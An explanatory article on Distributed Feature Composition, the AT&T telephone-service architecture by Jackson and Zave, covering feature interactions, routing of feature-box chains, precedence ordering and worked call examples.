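# Distributed Feature Composition and architectures that prevent feature interactions by construction

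## What goes wrong when features that each work are combined?

Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) is an architecture for telephone services, a set of rules about the parts of the software and how they may affect one another. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived it in December 1996, and a team at AT&T later used it to build voice-over-IP services, which carry telephone calls over the internet. According to the project's own history, *Distributed Feature Composition*, Jackson and Zave designed it in response to the feature-interaction problem. Engineers can test two telephone features, such as call forwarding and voice mail, and find that each works on its own. When a customer subscribes to both, the telephone may still do something that nobody intended.

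The problem is much older than DFC. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), computer-controlled telephone switches made features possible in the 1960s, and developers have thought of telephone software in terms of features ever since. Her annotated reading list, *About Feature Interaction*, dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s. She blames it for software bugs, cost and schedule overruns, and unhappy users. In a 2003 talk, *From Architecture to Requirements*, she said the organisation behind one large telephone switch produced one line of code per meeting.

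### What counts as an interaction

A feature is an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose and often optional. Zave writes a system that developers have described feature by feature as

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …

Here B is the base description, which in telephony covers the basic service of connecting people so they can talk, and each F is a module describing one feature. The plus sign stands for a composition operator, the rule that determines what the system does when several of these descriptions apply to the same situation. One operator might let a specific exception override a general feature, while another might choose between features by priority.

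Zave defines a feature interaction as any way in which one or more features modify or influence another in determining what the whole system does. The influence need not be harmful. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, count only harmful interactions. In their model, two or more features interact if their combination violates a specification (a statement of how the system should behave) and no smaller subset of them does. They adopt this definition for simplicity and grant that features often cooperate on purpose, as locking and transaction management do in a database. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad, which her example of the busy line contradicts.

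A busy treatment is a feature that handles a call to someone who is already on the phone. It might forward the new call, interrupt the conversation, try again later or offer voice mail. Zave supposes that each treatment's description consists of an action, an enabling condition and a priority. In any busy situation, the composition operator then carries out only the action of the enabled treatment with the highest priority.

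Suppose treatment T1 offers voice mail whenever condition E1 holds, and treatment T2, which has higher priority, forwards the call whenever condition E2 holds. If the line is busy and both conditions hold, T2 forwards the call and the caller never hears the voice-mail greeting, although the description of T1, read alone, requires it. This is an interaction because T2 has changed what T1 does, and the designers intended it.

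Without the operator, whoever adds T2 must also change T1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2". A third treatment with a still higher priority would turn that into "E1 and not E2 and not E3", and would require a change to T2 as well. Among n treatments, the conditions would contain n(n − 1)/2 of these exceptions. Atlee (2015), in *Feature Modularity*, calls the result "death by exceptions", a phrase borrowed from Zave. With the operator, each module stays as written, and composition produces the exceptions. This is why Zave calls interaction an inevitable by-product of modularity. Developers can add modules easily because no module mentions the others, but this also means that a module's text doesn't show how the others will affect it.

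In Zave's example, Call Blocking and Voice Mail interact badly. When a call arrives from a number on the subscriber's blocked list, Call Blocking sends back the ringing tone without ringing any phone. Voice Mail takes a message when nobody answers. If a subscriber has both features, the blocked call goes unanswered, which triggers Voice Mail, and the subscriber gets a message from the caller they blocked.

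In the busy-line example, one feature did not do what its description required, but the outcome was right. Here both features follow their descriptions, and the outcome defeats the purpose of one of them. Whether an interaction is good depends on what the subscriber wanted, so a check that each feature followed its description would flag the good interaction and pass the bad one.

Zave accepts that this boundary is often subjective, and she gives an example in which the same forwarding settings should produce opposite results. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is at Carol's phone, a call for Alice should reach Carol. But if Bob is on holiday, Alice has borrowed his office and Carol is Bob's secretary, Carol should receive only the calls that people dialled to Bob.

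Some interactions are useful. For example, a physician phones a patient from home, and an Identification feature shows the patient the physician's professional number instead of the home number. The patient misses the call and returns it later. Because the return call goes to the professional number, the physician's Find Me feature can route it to whatever phone is nearest the physician. Neither feature could produce this result alone, and an architecture that prevented all interaction would rule it out.

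### How many combinations there are

Twenty features make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Testing every pair is feasible at this size, but it will miss any interaction that appears only when a third feature is present. To catch those interactions too, the engineer has to consider every set of two or more features. Apel and colleagues give the number of such sets for n features as 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is 1,048,555 for twenty features. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, and Atlee says a real telephone system has more than a thousand features, from several providers and sometimes in several versions at once.

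These figures count the feature combinations that might interact. Apel and colleagues expect far fewer interactions to actually occur, since otherwise nobody could run a system built from features. But it is not obvious in advance which combinations are dangerous in a given system.

The problem appeared early in telephony because all telephone features modify the same basic service, but it occurs in other fields too. Apel and colleagues describe an e-mail system with one feature for encryption and another for automatic forwarding. A host receives an encrypted message and forwards it to a third host whose public key it lacks, so the message goes out in plain text. Atlee gives examples from cars. In the 2010 Toyota Prius, the hybrid brakes and the anti-lock brakes interacted so that braking force fell after the anti-lock system had acted, which lengthened the stopping distance; she lists 62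 reported crashes and 12 injuries. Cruise control also interacts with traction control, which drivers feel as sudden acceleration, and the remedy was to advise them not to use cruise control on slippery roads. The problem has recently come up again in AI safety, where proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would have researchers assemble mathematical models of the world from libraries of separately written components. Each component might be sound on its own but misleading when combined with others.

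### Detect, resolve or constrain

Engineers have tried finding interactions before release, resolving them while the features run, and choosing an architecture that limits what features can do to one another.

To detect interactions formally, an analyst writes down a property for each feature, confirms that each feature satisfies its property when it runs alone, then composes the features and checks whether all the properties still hold. If one fails, the analyst has found an interaction. In *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) saw real merit in this method, partly because writing a formal description exposes hidden assumptions, but judged that most published results were still proofs of concept. Because the number of combinations grows so fast, many researchers had turned to filtering, in which a quick first pass discards combinations that are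 unlikely to interact and leaves the rest for more laborious analysis, much of it by hand.

A new feature may also legitimately change what older features are supposed to do. In one of Atlee's examples, freephone service changes who pays for a call. Other features refine what it means for a line to be "busy". A property that was true of the old system may then fail in the new one even though nothing has gone wrong. Atlee quotes Zave as saying of the whole telephone network, "I have not been able to think of a single interesting assertion" that would hold with all its features present.

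Resolution at run time leaves the features unchanged and settles conflicts when they arise. Calder and colleagues give a simple example of a conflict, in which a subscriber has both call waiting, which signals a second caller during a conversation, and forwarding on busy. When a second call arrives while she is talking, either feature can handle it only if the other does not. In one scheme that Atlee describes, the features run in parallel, and a separate module for each output collects the actions they propose and chooses between them. The advantage is that the module takes every proposed action into account, but it still needs a rule for choosing, and the right rule is not always clear. For example, if a call to one person is forwarded to another and nobody answers, whose voice mail should take the message may depend on whether the first number belongs to a sales group or to somebody on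 a long leave of absence.

Jackson and Zave took the architectural approach, and Zave explained why in a 2003 talk. Requirements for individual telephone features could be quite detailed, she said, but those for interactions were haphazard and usually superficial, and there were none for the network as a whole. She attributed this to the networks' piecemeal growth since the 1960s, the highly ambiguous meaning of an address, and users' conflicting goals. In the mid-1990s, no progress on requirements seemed possible.

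Detecting bad interactions requires a statement of correct behaviour to check against, and the telephone network had hardly any. An architecture can prevent some bad interactions without such a statement. Zave gives the example of one feature overwriting another's variable, which cannot happen if the rules give features no variables in common, whatever the features are for. She also wanted the architecture to produce good interactions automatically. For instance, forwarding a call to a new address would invoke the features belonging to that address. She concluded from the experience that "sometimes architecture must precede requirements". Calder and colleagues list DFC among the few approaches with reports of industrial-scale use, though they thought the published evidence on software-engineering methods in general was too thin for strong conclusions.

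### Pipes and filters

Jackson and Zave adapted a style called pipes and filters. In *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, Garlan and Shaw (1994) define a filter as a component that reads streams of data at its inputs, transforms them, and writes streams of data at its outputs. Pipes carry the output of one filter to the input of another. Filters share no state, so none can read or alter data stored inside another, and no filter refers to the specific filters it is connected to. A designer can therefore join any two filters whose data formats match, and can add or replace one without rewriting the rest. The best-known examples are Unix command lines, where a user connects small programs so that each processes the output of the one before it.

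Suppose a file contains the lines "Paris", "london" and "Rome". One filter passes on only the lines that begin with a capital letter, and another changes every letter to lower case. If the capital-letter filter runs first, the output is "paris" and "rome". If the lower-case filter runs first, no capitals remain and the output is empty. A university course handout, *Pipeline Architecture*, notes that Unix commands can also give different results depending on whether a test comes before or after a transformation.

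Neither filter has a fault, and neither can access the other's internals, but they still interact through the text that passes between them and through their order. The pipe-and-filter style prevents them from interacting in other ways, such as through shared variables, which makes it attractive to someone who has to reason about a thousand features.

Garlan and Shaw warn that pipes and filters typically handle interactive applications badly, and a telephone call is interactive throughout. DFC departs from the plain pipe-and-filter style by letting signals travel along the chain in both directions. Atlee sees another drawback in putting features in series. Their order resolves conflicts, because it sets priorities and no two features react to the same event at once. But the resolution is implicit, so an engineer who wants to know why one feature prevailed over another will not find the reason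 written in either feature.

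## How does Distributed Feature Composition assemble a call?

In DFC, feature boxes are independent, like filters, and small telephone calls serve as the pipes between them. When one person phones another, the system builds a chain of feature boxes between the two telephones and links each box to the next with a plain two-party connection called an internal call. In their 2002 patent on the original design, *Telecommunications network system and method*, Jackson and Zave describe internal calls as featureless. They carry voice and signals, while the boxes provide everything a subscriber would recognise as a service.

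A customer call is what a person would describe as "calling B". Zave and Jackson (2008), in *Routing extensions for telecommunication network system and method*, treat this as an informal notion, and the system itself handles only internal calls. A usage is the graph of all the boxes and internal calls serving the people in a conversation at a given moment. If the caller has one feature and the person called has another, the usage is a line of four boxes joined by three internal calls, with a telephone's interface at each end and the two feature boxes between them.

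### Boxes and internal calls

Every telephone on the network has a line interface box, which translates between the telephone's own signals and those of DFC. For example, if the box receives a message that the other person is busy, it plays the busy tone. A port is the point where a box attaches to an internal call. The line interface box has only one, so it can take part in only one such call at a time, and any service that involves several calls at once must come from a feature box. A three-way calling box needs three ports, and a conference box for ten people needs eleven, including one for the operator.

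A feature box fully controls its internal calls. It can join or separate their voice channels, play announcements, record speech and listen for tones. It can also pass signals on, suppress them or add its own.

In the original design, a central switch carries all the internal calls and contains the router, which decides where each of them goes. Setting up and ending an internal call works as follows:

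1. A port on one box sends a setup message to the router.
2. The router chooses a box to receive the call, and the switch forwards the message to that box.
3. If the receiving box has no idle port, it replies with a "quickbusy" message and the attempt is over. Otherwise it reserves a port and replies with the port's name.
4. The switch opens a two-way voice channel between the two ports.
5. While the internal call lasts, either port can send status messages, such as "busy" or "ringing".
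6. Either port can end the call with a teardown message, and the switch then disconnects the voice channel.

Bond, Cheung and colleagues describe these connections as "little telephone calls" in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*. Signals on them wait in queues of unlimited length. They explain that a more tightly synchronised connection would not work because new events can start at either end of the chain or in the middle. For instance, the caller may hang up while the other telephone is starting to ring, and a box between them may be playing an announcement.

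Most feature boxes are free boxes, which are interchangeable copies of a type. The system takes any available copy when a usage needs one, and Jackson and Zave assume that the supply never runs out. A free box can stay occupied with no call in progress, as when a messaging box waits between attempts to deliver a recorded message.

Call Waiting, however, needs the same box for all of B's calls. If B is talking and a second person phones, the second call has to reach the Call Waiting box that is already handling B's conversation, because a fresh copy would have no connection to that conversation. The original design therefore ties one Call Waiting box, called a bound box, to B's line interface and sends all of B's calls through it. Two chains can join only at a bound box. The design also has addressable boxes, which have their own telephone numbers. People who want to join a conference dial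 the number of the conference box, which checks their password and connects them.

### Zones and data

DFC divides the chain into three zones according to why a feature applies. The source zone comes first and holds the features the caller subscribes to, such as Originating Call Screening, which stops calls to numbers on a list. The dialed zone comes next and holds features that the dialled string invokes, whoever is calling. For example, dialling 0 before a number might invoke Collect, which asks the person called to pay. The target zone comes last and holds the features of the person called, such as Call Forwarding on Busy. A feature can belong to more than one zone. Call Waiting belongs to both the source and target zones because it has to be present whether its subscriber placed or received the first call.

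The router uses two sets of data to decide which boxes belong in a chain. Subscription data records who has which features. Every customer counts as a subscriber to compulsory features such as Emergency Break-In, which lets emergency services interrupt a conversation. Specification data describes the features from the outside: the box types that provide each feature, the zones in which they apply, and their precedence, a declared partial order on the feature boxes. Once the router knows a box's type, it finds the box using configuration data, a directory of the existing boxes and the telephone number of each line interface.

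Operational data, such as speed-dialling codes, forwarding numbers and screening lists, is separate from all of this and belongs to the features. DFC partitions it by feature, so the boxes of one feature can share data but can't share it with the boxes of another. Automatic Callback, for example, has one box that stores the number of a caller whom nobody answered and another that reads the number when the subscriber asks to return the call. A box can also keep its own data while it is in use. A Collect box does this with the caller's recorded request that the other person pay.

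### What the router does with a setup message

A setup message contains these fields:

- **source**: the number on whose behalf the box is placing the call;
- **dialed**: the string that the caller dialled;
- **target**: the number the call is meant to reach, which may be empty at first;
- **command**: an instruction to the router, sometimes with a modifier that names zones or a box type;
- **route**: the routing list, which contains the feature boxes still to come.

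Each entry in the routing list pairs a box type with a zone. The router uses the zone to determine whose bound box to select, because a type such as Call Waiting can appear twice in one chain, once for the caller and once for the person called.

As Zave and Jackson set out the procedure in the routing patent, the router does the following each time a setup message arrives.

1. **Fill in the target.** If the target field is empty and the dialled string is a valid address, copy the dialled string into the target field.
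2. **Revise the routing list** according to the command:
   - *new*: discard any old list. Look up the source's features, the features that the dialled string invokes and the target's features, put each group in an order that agrees with precedence, and join the three groups end to end.
   - *update*: recompute only the zones that the modifier names. Put each one in place of the old version of that zone, or insert it if the list has no such zone.
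   - *continue*: leave the list as it is.
   - *direct*: replace the list with part of the target's own target zone, starting at the box type that the modifier names.
3. **Choose the next box.** If the list contains any entries, remove the first and send the message, with the shortened list, to a box of that type. If the list is empty, send the message to the target's line interface.

*New* and *continue* are really special cases of *update*. *New* recomputes all three zones and *continue* recomputes none.

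*Direct* is more unusual because it lets a box name another box. Zave and Jackson illustrate it with a family telephone that has essential features, which always apply, and optional ones. One family member also has a personal number with its own features. A call to that number passes through the personal features and reaches a box called Mobile Visitor. This box uses *direct* to continue the call at another box, Host, which is at the start of the telephone's essential features. The call therefore skips only the telephone's optional features. The router allows this only if the two boxes belong to the same feature and the target subscribes to the second box.

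A box may copy the routing list from an incoming setup message to an outgoing one, or replace it with an empty list, but it may not examine the list, so it can't use it to find out which features come next. Zave and Jackson say that static analysis, which checks a program's text without running it, can enforce the restrictions on setup messages.

### A box that does nothing

The easiest feature box to understand is the null box, which provides no feature. It has one port for receiving calls and one for placing them. When it receives a call, it copies the setup message, sets the command to *continue* and places a second internal call. It joins the two voice channels and forwards every signal from either side to the other. If the next box refuses the second call, the null box sends a busy message upstream, towards the caller. When one of its calls ends, it ends the other.

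Apart from a slight delay, neither person on the call could tell whether the chain contained ten null boxes or none. *Protocol extensions for telecommunications network systems and method* (Jackson and Zave, 2004) includes a program for a two-port "transparent box" in Promela, a language for modelling processes that run at the same time.

A working feature box departs from this behaviour only when its feature has something to do. For example, a Call Forwarding on Busy box acts as a null box until the person called turns out to be busy. Bond and colleagues call this property transparency, meaning that a box with no function to perform is unobservable. Transparency allows the router to put a box into every usage where its feature might apply. DFC's rules make transparency possible but don't guarantee it. A careless programmer could still write a forwarding box that discards the signals it doesn't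 recognise, which would interfere with every feature that relies on those signals.

The second property, autonomy, means that when a box departs from null behaviour, it can perform its function without help from other boxes. When the forwarding box receives the message that B is busy, it can withhold that message and place a call to another number, because it controls the internal calls on both sides of it. The box upstream doesn't need any code for forwarding.

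The third property is context independence: a box neither has nor needs information about what is at the other end of its calls. A forwarding box receives the same kinds of message whether its neighbour is a screening box or a telephone's line interface. Jackson and Zave want this information withheld because a programmer who had it could make the box behave differently next to particular features. The boxes of a single feature, such as Mobile Visitor and Host, are an exception, since the same developers design them to work together.

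Bond and colleagues list optionality alongside these three, meaning that an engineer can leave out any feature. The remaining boxes in the chain will still connect because they all use the same protocol.

### One call from beginning to end

Suppose A subscribes to Speed Calling, which turns short codes into full telephone numbers, and to Originating Call Screening. B subscribes to Call Forwarding on Busy. All three features use free boxes. A has stored B's number under the code 5, and now picks up the telephone and dials 5.

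A's line interface sends the router a setup message with A as the source, "5" as the dialled string, an empty target, an empty routing list and the command *new*. Since "5" isn't a complete telephone number, the router leaves the target empty. It finds A's two features for the source zone, and precedence puts Speed Calling before Originating Call Screening, so that the screening box will see a full number. The code invokes no feature in the dialed zone. The target zone is also empty, because the router doesn't yet have a target whose subscriptions it could look up. The routing list is therefore

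Speed Calling, Originating Call Screening.

The router removes the first entry and sends the message to an available Speed Calling box. The first internal call links A's line interface to that box, which received a list containing only Originating Call Screening.

The Speed Calling box looks up 5 in its feature's operational data and finds B's number. It places its outgoing call with B's number in the target field and the command *update*, naming the target zone. This is address translation, the replacement of the source or target address of a call. The router now has a target, so it looks up B's subscriptions and adds B's target zone to the list:

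Originating Call Screening, Call Forwarding on Busy.

The router removes the first entry again and sends the message to a screening box, which compares B's number with A's list of forbidden numbers. If B's number is forbidden, the screening box places no onward call. Otherwise it behaves as a null box and sends the message on with the command *continue*. The router then takes the last remaining entry off the routing list and chooses a forwarding box. That box also continues the call, and because the routing list is now empty, the router sends the message to B's line interface. If B's telephone is free, it rings.

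| Internal call | Placed by | Command | Target | Routing list after revision | Received by | List received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's line interface | *new* | empty | Speed Calling, Screening | Speed Calling | Screening |
| 2 | Speed Calling | *update* (target) | B | Screening, Forwarding | Screening | Forwarding |
| 3 | Screening | *continue* | B | Forwarding | Forwarding | empty |
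| 4 | Forwarding | *continue* | B | empty | B's line interface | empty |

When B answers, the voice path runs through all four internal calls, because each of the three feature boxes has joined its incoming and outgoing voice channels. If A had dialled B's full number, the router would have found the target and put all three features on the list at the first step. The Speed Calling box would still have been in the chain, but as a null box.

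Now suppose that B is already talking to D, who called earlier. D's call also went through a Call Forwarding on Busy box, but that box is a separate copy with no connection to the one in A's chain. The first three internal calls form as before. When the fourth setup message reaches B's line interface, the only port there is in use, so the line interface replies with "quickbusy". This reply signals to the forwarding box in A's chain that B is busy.

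The forwarding box now looks up the number to which B forwards calls, say C's, in its feature's operational data. It then tries the fourth internal call again, with C as the target and the command *update* for the target zone. The router looks up C's features and puts them on the list, which is the good interaction that Zave wanted forwarding to produce automatically. If C has no features, the message goes straight to C's line interface, and the usage again has four internal calls. If any of B's target features had still been on the list, C's would have replaced them, but the boxes already in the chain remain in either case.

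Neither Speed Calling nor Originating Call Screening receives any sign that B was busy. The screening box has already checked B's number, so C will receive the call even if A's list forbids calls to C. If B has given no forwarding number, the forwarding box sends a busy message upstream. The other two feature boxes pass it along, and A's line interface turns it into a busy tone.

### Why the router never reads a feature's own data

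When the DFC router finds that a subscriber has forwarding, it inserts a forwarding box, and the box determines whether to forward the call. Likewise, the router inserts a screening box without comparing the dialled number with the screening list. DFC doesn't allow the router to look up B's forwarding number itself, although doing so could have saved some work in this example. The router would then have needed a forwarding box only when B was busy, or perhaps none at all.

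The router does not interpret forwarding numbers, so that developers can add features without changing it. If it did, it would contain part of the forwarding feature, and soon parts of screening, speed calling and all the other features. Each new feature could then require a change to a program on which all the others depend. To add a feature in DFC, the developer describes one new box type, or occasionally a few, and supplies the rules for including them in a chain. The router treats this as more data and follows the same procedure as before.

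An engineer can also work out which boxes will be in B's target zone, and in what order, from subscriptions and precedence alone. The numbers in B's forwarding settings have no effect until the box acts on them. The drawback is that DFC includes boxes that usually do nothing, since every call to B passes through a forwarding box even when B is available to answer.

### A conversation with no central record

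Earlier telephone architectures commonly followed the Intelligent Network, a conceptual model based on a call between two parties. *Telecommunications network system and method* says that such a model has serious difficulty with features that connect more than two people, such as conferencing and call queuing. If the software keeps one record for the call, with a caller and a callee, its designers have to decide what happens to that record when a third person joins, and whether there are now two calls or one.

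DFC has no such record. Zave's 1998 tutorial, "'Calls considered harmful' and other observations", explains some of the thinking behind the invention, according to the project history, *Distributed Feature Composition*.

Suppose B subscribes to Call Waiting and is talking to A. Their usage passes through B's bound Call Waiting box, which has one port connected towards A, one towards B's telephone and a third that is idle. Then C phones B. The router builds C's chain one box at a time until it reaches the entry for Call Waiting. Because this is a bound type, the router sends the setup message to the box B is already using, which accepts the call at its third port. The two chains now meet at this box, so it can alert B with a tone and, when B asks for the other caller, switch B's voice channel from A to C.

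The boxes in A's chain don't need to handle C, and the router has followed its ordinary steps. If A hangs up, the teardown travels along A's chain, one internal call after another, until it reaches the Call Waiting box. B and C can continue talking.

Three-way calling makes a usage fork in a similar way. When the subscriber asks to add someone to a conversation, the Three-Way Calling box keeps the existing connection and places another internal call from its spare port. The router then extends a second branch towards the new person, and the box mixes the voices of all three. Again, no program needs a list of everyone in the conversation.

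The system still has to store some information about each usage, but it keeps this information where the next step will need it. A Call Waiting box keeps track of its own three ports. The rest of the route travels in the setup message, so the router needs to keep no record of a chain once it has sent the message to the next box. DFC therefore doesn't need a single central router either. In the version of the protocol that Jackson and Zave wrote for packet networks such as the internet, a system can have any number of routers. A port that places a call starts with only its own address and a router's address. The reply to the setup message contains the address of the port at the other end, and from then on the two ports exchange signals directly.

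### What later versions added

According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the later *DFC Manual* adds mobile addresses, multimedia transmission, reverse routing and many smaller improvements to the original design.

A mobile address has no permanent connection to any telephone. Its owner subscribes to a feature that either forwards every call to the device the owner is using or tries several devices, one after another or all at once. In one of Zave and Jackson's examples, a customer borrows somebody else's telephone and reaches an authentication box, which prompts for a password. The box then places a call with the customer's mobile address in the source field and the command *new*, so the router applies the customer's own features to the call.

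To support this, Zave and Jackson tied bound boxes to addresses instead of line interfaces, which made addressable boxes unnecessary. A conference box could be an ordinary bound box belonging to an address the service provider owns, and callers could reach it through other addresses that forward to that one. The box could still identify the number a caller had dialled, because the setup message keeps the dialled string when the target changes.

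The later design also partitions some operational data by customer, so different features can share data about the same customer, which the strict partition by feature had not allowed. Every feature that chooses among a person's devices needs all of that person's addresses, and keeping a separate copy for each feature would be wasteful. A box can read a customer's data only if it joined the usage as part of the source or target zone of one of that customer's addresses.

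In the multimedia version, an internal call can have any number of media channels, or none, whereas the original design gave it exactly one for voice. Boxes open and close each channel with explicit signals that carry the channel's number, so a box can handle video separately from voice. Someone in a voice conversation can therefore refuse a request to add video and go on talking. Speech recognisers, recorders and announcement servers also became part of the network, each with its own interface box. A feature box that needs one of them places an internal call to it, using the same protocol it uses to reach a telephone.

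## How does the order of features decide the outcome?

When A dials the code 5, the router puts Speed Calling before Originating Call Screening because precedence requires it. If the order were reversed and both programs stayed the same, the screening box would compare "5" with A's list of forbidden telephone numbers, find no match and let the call continue. Speed Calling would then replace the 5 with B's number, and the call would go through even if the list forbade calls to B. Teenagers could get round their parents' screening by storing the forbidden numbers under short codes.

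### The precedence relation

Precedence is a relation between pairs, each consisting of a box type and a zone. If T is the set of box types and Z is the set {source, dialed, target}, precedence is a relation ≺ on T × Z. The declaration

(Speed Calling, source) ≺ (Originating Call Screening, source)

means that a Speed Calling box comes before a screening box in the source zone of any routing list that contains both. To be a partial order, the relation must satisfy two conditions:

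- no pair precedes itself;
- if p ≺ q and q ≺ r, then p ≺ r.

Together these exclude cycles, so designers can't require each of two boxes to precede the other. They can leave two boxes unrelated, in which case the router may put either one first. If they declare nothing about the order of the n boxes in a zone, all n! orders are allowed. Designers who leave two boxes unrelated are therefore in effect claiming that their order doesn't matter, and the router can't check that claim.

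The zone is part of the pair because a box type may need different positions in different zones. Zimmer and Atlee (2012), in *Ordering Features by Category*, say that an authentication feature should generally be the one closest to its subscriber, so that people must prove their identity before using the subscriber's other features. The closest position is first in the source zone, which begins at the subscriber's telephone, and last in the target zone, which ends at the subscriber's telephone.

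Precedence applies only to boxes on the same routing list. When a Three-Way Calling box starts a second branch, the router builds a separate list for that branch, so precedence doesn't order the boxes on one branch relative to those on the other. The same is true when two chains join at a Call Waiting box, because each caller's features came from a different list.

Rerouting can even reverse the declared order. Suppose precedence puts Call Blocking before Voice Mail in the target zone, and B and C each subscribe to both. B forwards a call from A to C. The chain now contains B's Call Blocking, Voice Mail and forwarding boxes, followed by C's Call Blocking and Voice Mail boxes, so C's Call Blocking comes after B's Voice Mail. If C has blocked A, C's Call Blocking box sends back the ringing tone, nobody answers, and B's Voice Mail takes a message. This outcome is reasonable because A was trying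 to reach B, but precedence did not determine it. Zimmer and Atlee order the features of different addresses by a separate set of principles, which Zave devised for address translation.

### Why position gives priority

A signal travels along the chain one box at a time, so the box nearest the signal's origin receives it first. That box may pass the signal on, change it, or absorb it, sending nothing further. Later boxes can respond only to what reaches them.

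Suppose B subscribes to Call Forwarding on Busy and to a Voice Mail feature that answers when the line is busy. When a call arrives while B is on another call, B's line interface sends a busy signal upstream.

If Voice Mail is nearer to B's telephone, it absorbs the busy signal and takes a message. The forwarding box never receives the signal, so B's forwarding number has no effect while Voice Mail is on. If forwarding is nearer, it absorbs the signal and tries the other number. If that line is also busy, the forwarding box can send a busy signal upstream, and Voice Mail then takes a message. B probably wants the second order, in which both features are useful.

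In Zave's example of the busy line, each treatment had an explicit priority, and a composition operator chose the treatment with the highest. In DFC, the busy treatment closest to the telephone has the highest priority because it receives the signal first. Treatments farther upstream can still act if that one fails.

The same position gives a box low priority for signals from the other direction. A setup message travels downstream, so the box farthest from B's telephone receives it first. In an example from Zimmer and Atlee, Return Call records the caller's number so that the subscriber can phone back, and a do-not-disturb version of Voice Mail immediately offers to take a message. Both features work if Return Call comes first, because it records the number and passes the call on. If Voice Mail comes first, it answers and Return Call records nothing.

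Designers therefore need to know where each relevant signal begins before they can order the features. They also have to treat sound separately, because a box's position does not give it the same control over tones and announcements in the voice channel as it does over signals.

### Five features and 120 orders

In her FAQ sheet, Zave describes a subscriber who may have any combination of five features and may switch each one on or off at any time. Different people might have built them in different years. Call Blocking and Voice Mail work as described earlier. The other three are:

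- **Selective Call Forwarding**, which forwards chosen calls to another number;
- **Quiet Time**, which tells callers that the subscriber does not want to be disturbed, asks whether the call is urgent, and disconnects them if it isn't;
- **Parallel Ringing**, which rings the subscriber's phone and several others at once, stops the rest when somebody answers one, and reports busy only when every attempt has failed.

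Five boxes have 5! = 120 possible orders. Zave's sheet lists four things that might go wrong. We can use DFC's rules to turn these into ordering constraints and count the orders that remain, which her sheet doesn't do. All five boxes are in the target zone, so "before" here means closer to the caller.

The first failure, in which a blocked caller leaves a message, happens if Voice Mail is upstream of Call Blocking, where it receives the ringing signal. If Call Blocking comes first, the blocked call never reaches a Voice Mail box.

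In the second failure, Selective Call Forwarding forwards a call, nobody answers, and Voice Mail is no longer available to take a message. This happens in DFC if forwarding comes first, because the new target's features then replace the subscriber's remaining features on the routing list, including Voice Mail. Voice Mail must therefore come before forwarding.

In the third failure, the subscriber has arranged to forward a particular caller's calls so that they get through. Quiet Time answers first, the caller says the call isn't urgent, and Quiet Time disconnects it. Putting forwarding before Quiet Time prevents this failure, because the router then drops Quiet Time from the list as it forwards the call. This is the same replacement of features that caused the second failure.

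The subscriber's own phone may be busy while Parallel Ringing is still trying others. If Voice Mail stands between Parallel Ringing and that phone, it intercepts the busy signal and answers. Parallel Ringing treats this as a successful attempt and stops ringing the other phones. If Voice Mail comes before Parallel Ringing, Voice Mail receives a busy signal only after every phone has failed.

These four constraints leave three orders. All three begin with Call Blocking and Voice Mail and put forwarding before Quiet Time, but Parallel Ringing can go before, between or after forwarding and Quiet Time. Quiet Time should ask the caller whether the call is urgent before any phone rings, so it must also come before Parallel Ringing, which makes the other phones ring.

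| What goes wrong | Constraint that prevents it | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked caller leaves a message | Call Blocking before Voice Mail | 60 |
| Nobody takes a message when a forwarded call goes unanswered | Voice Mail before Selective Call Forwarding | 20 |
| Quiet Time disconnects a call meant for forwarding | Selective Call Forwarding before Quiet Time | 5 |
| One busy phone triggers Voice Mail while others ring | Voice Mail before Parallel Ringing | 3 |
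| Phones ring before Quiet Time has asked its question | Quiet Time before Parallel Ringing | 1 |

The remaining order is Call Blocking, Voice Mail, Selective Call Forwarding, Quiet Time, Parallel Ringing. It works for all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of enabled features, because a box whose feature is switched off acts as a null box and doesn't change the order of the others.

Transparency also justifies rejecting a whole order because of one bad pair. On some calls every other box has nothing to do, so the two boxes behave as if they were alone. Zimmer and Atlee credit the formal version of this argument to Nejati, Sabetzadeh and colleagues (2008), whose work on automatically choosing orders used features from AT&T. The argument does not work in reverse, because an order with no bad pair can still fail when three features act on the same call.

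Changing the order also can't correct a box that sends the wrong signal. Quiet Time disconnects callers whose calls aren't urgent, so they can't leave a message. If the subscriber wants to let them leave one, moving Quiet Time won't help, but its programmer could make it send a busy signal instead of disconnecting. The Voice Mail box upstream would then respond as it does to any other busy signal.

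### Call Waiting with Three-Way Calling

The five features above act mostly before a conversation begins. Features that people use during a conversation are harder to order. *About Feature Interaction* calls the interactions of mid-call, multi-party and multi-device features "the most difficult and most mysterious category".

Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling are both used during a call, and on an ordinary North American telephone both respond to the flash, a brief press of the hook. With Call Waiting, a flash switches between two callers. With Three-Way Calling, one flash puts the other person on hold while the subscriber dials somebody else, and a second flash joins all three. A subscriber to both would expect to learn of a new call at any time, even during a three-way conversation, and would expect each flash to have the intended effect.

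Zimmer and Atlee treat Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling as bound, because each needs access to all the subscriber's signals, whichever call they concern. Suppose Call Waiting is next to B's telephone and Three-Way Calling is on the network side of it. B is talking to A, and the call uses two of Three-Way Calling's three ports. When C phones B, the setup message reaches Three-Way Calling first. That box needs one port to accept the call and another to pass it on to Call Waiting, but only one is free. The call stops there, C hears the busy tone, and B has in effect lost Call Waiting.

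The designers could give Three-Way Calling more ports, or make it a free box so that each call has its own copy. C's call would then reach Call Waiting, but both features would still use the flash as their signal. Call Waiting receives each flash first, and can absorb it when there is a second caller and pass it on otherwise. This usually gives the right result. But suppose B has flashed once and dialled D, and C's call arrives just before B flashes again to bring D into the conversation with A. Call Waiting absorbs the second flash and connects B to C. The information that B was adding D is in the Three-Way Calling box, where Call Waiting can't read it.

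Now suppose Three-Way Calling is next to the telephone instead. C's call reaches Call Waiting, and B hears the tone that announces it. B flashes to answer, but Three-Way Calling receives the flash. The tone was only a sound in the voice channel, so the box has received no signal that anyone is waiting. It treats the flash as a request to add somebody and puts A on hold.

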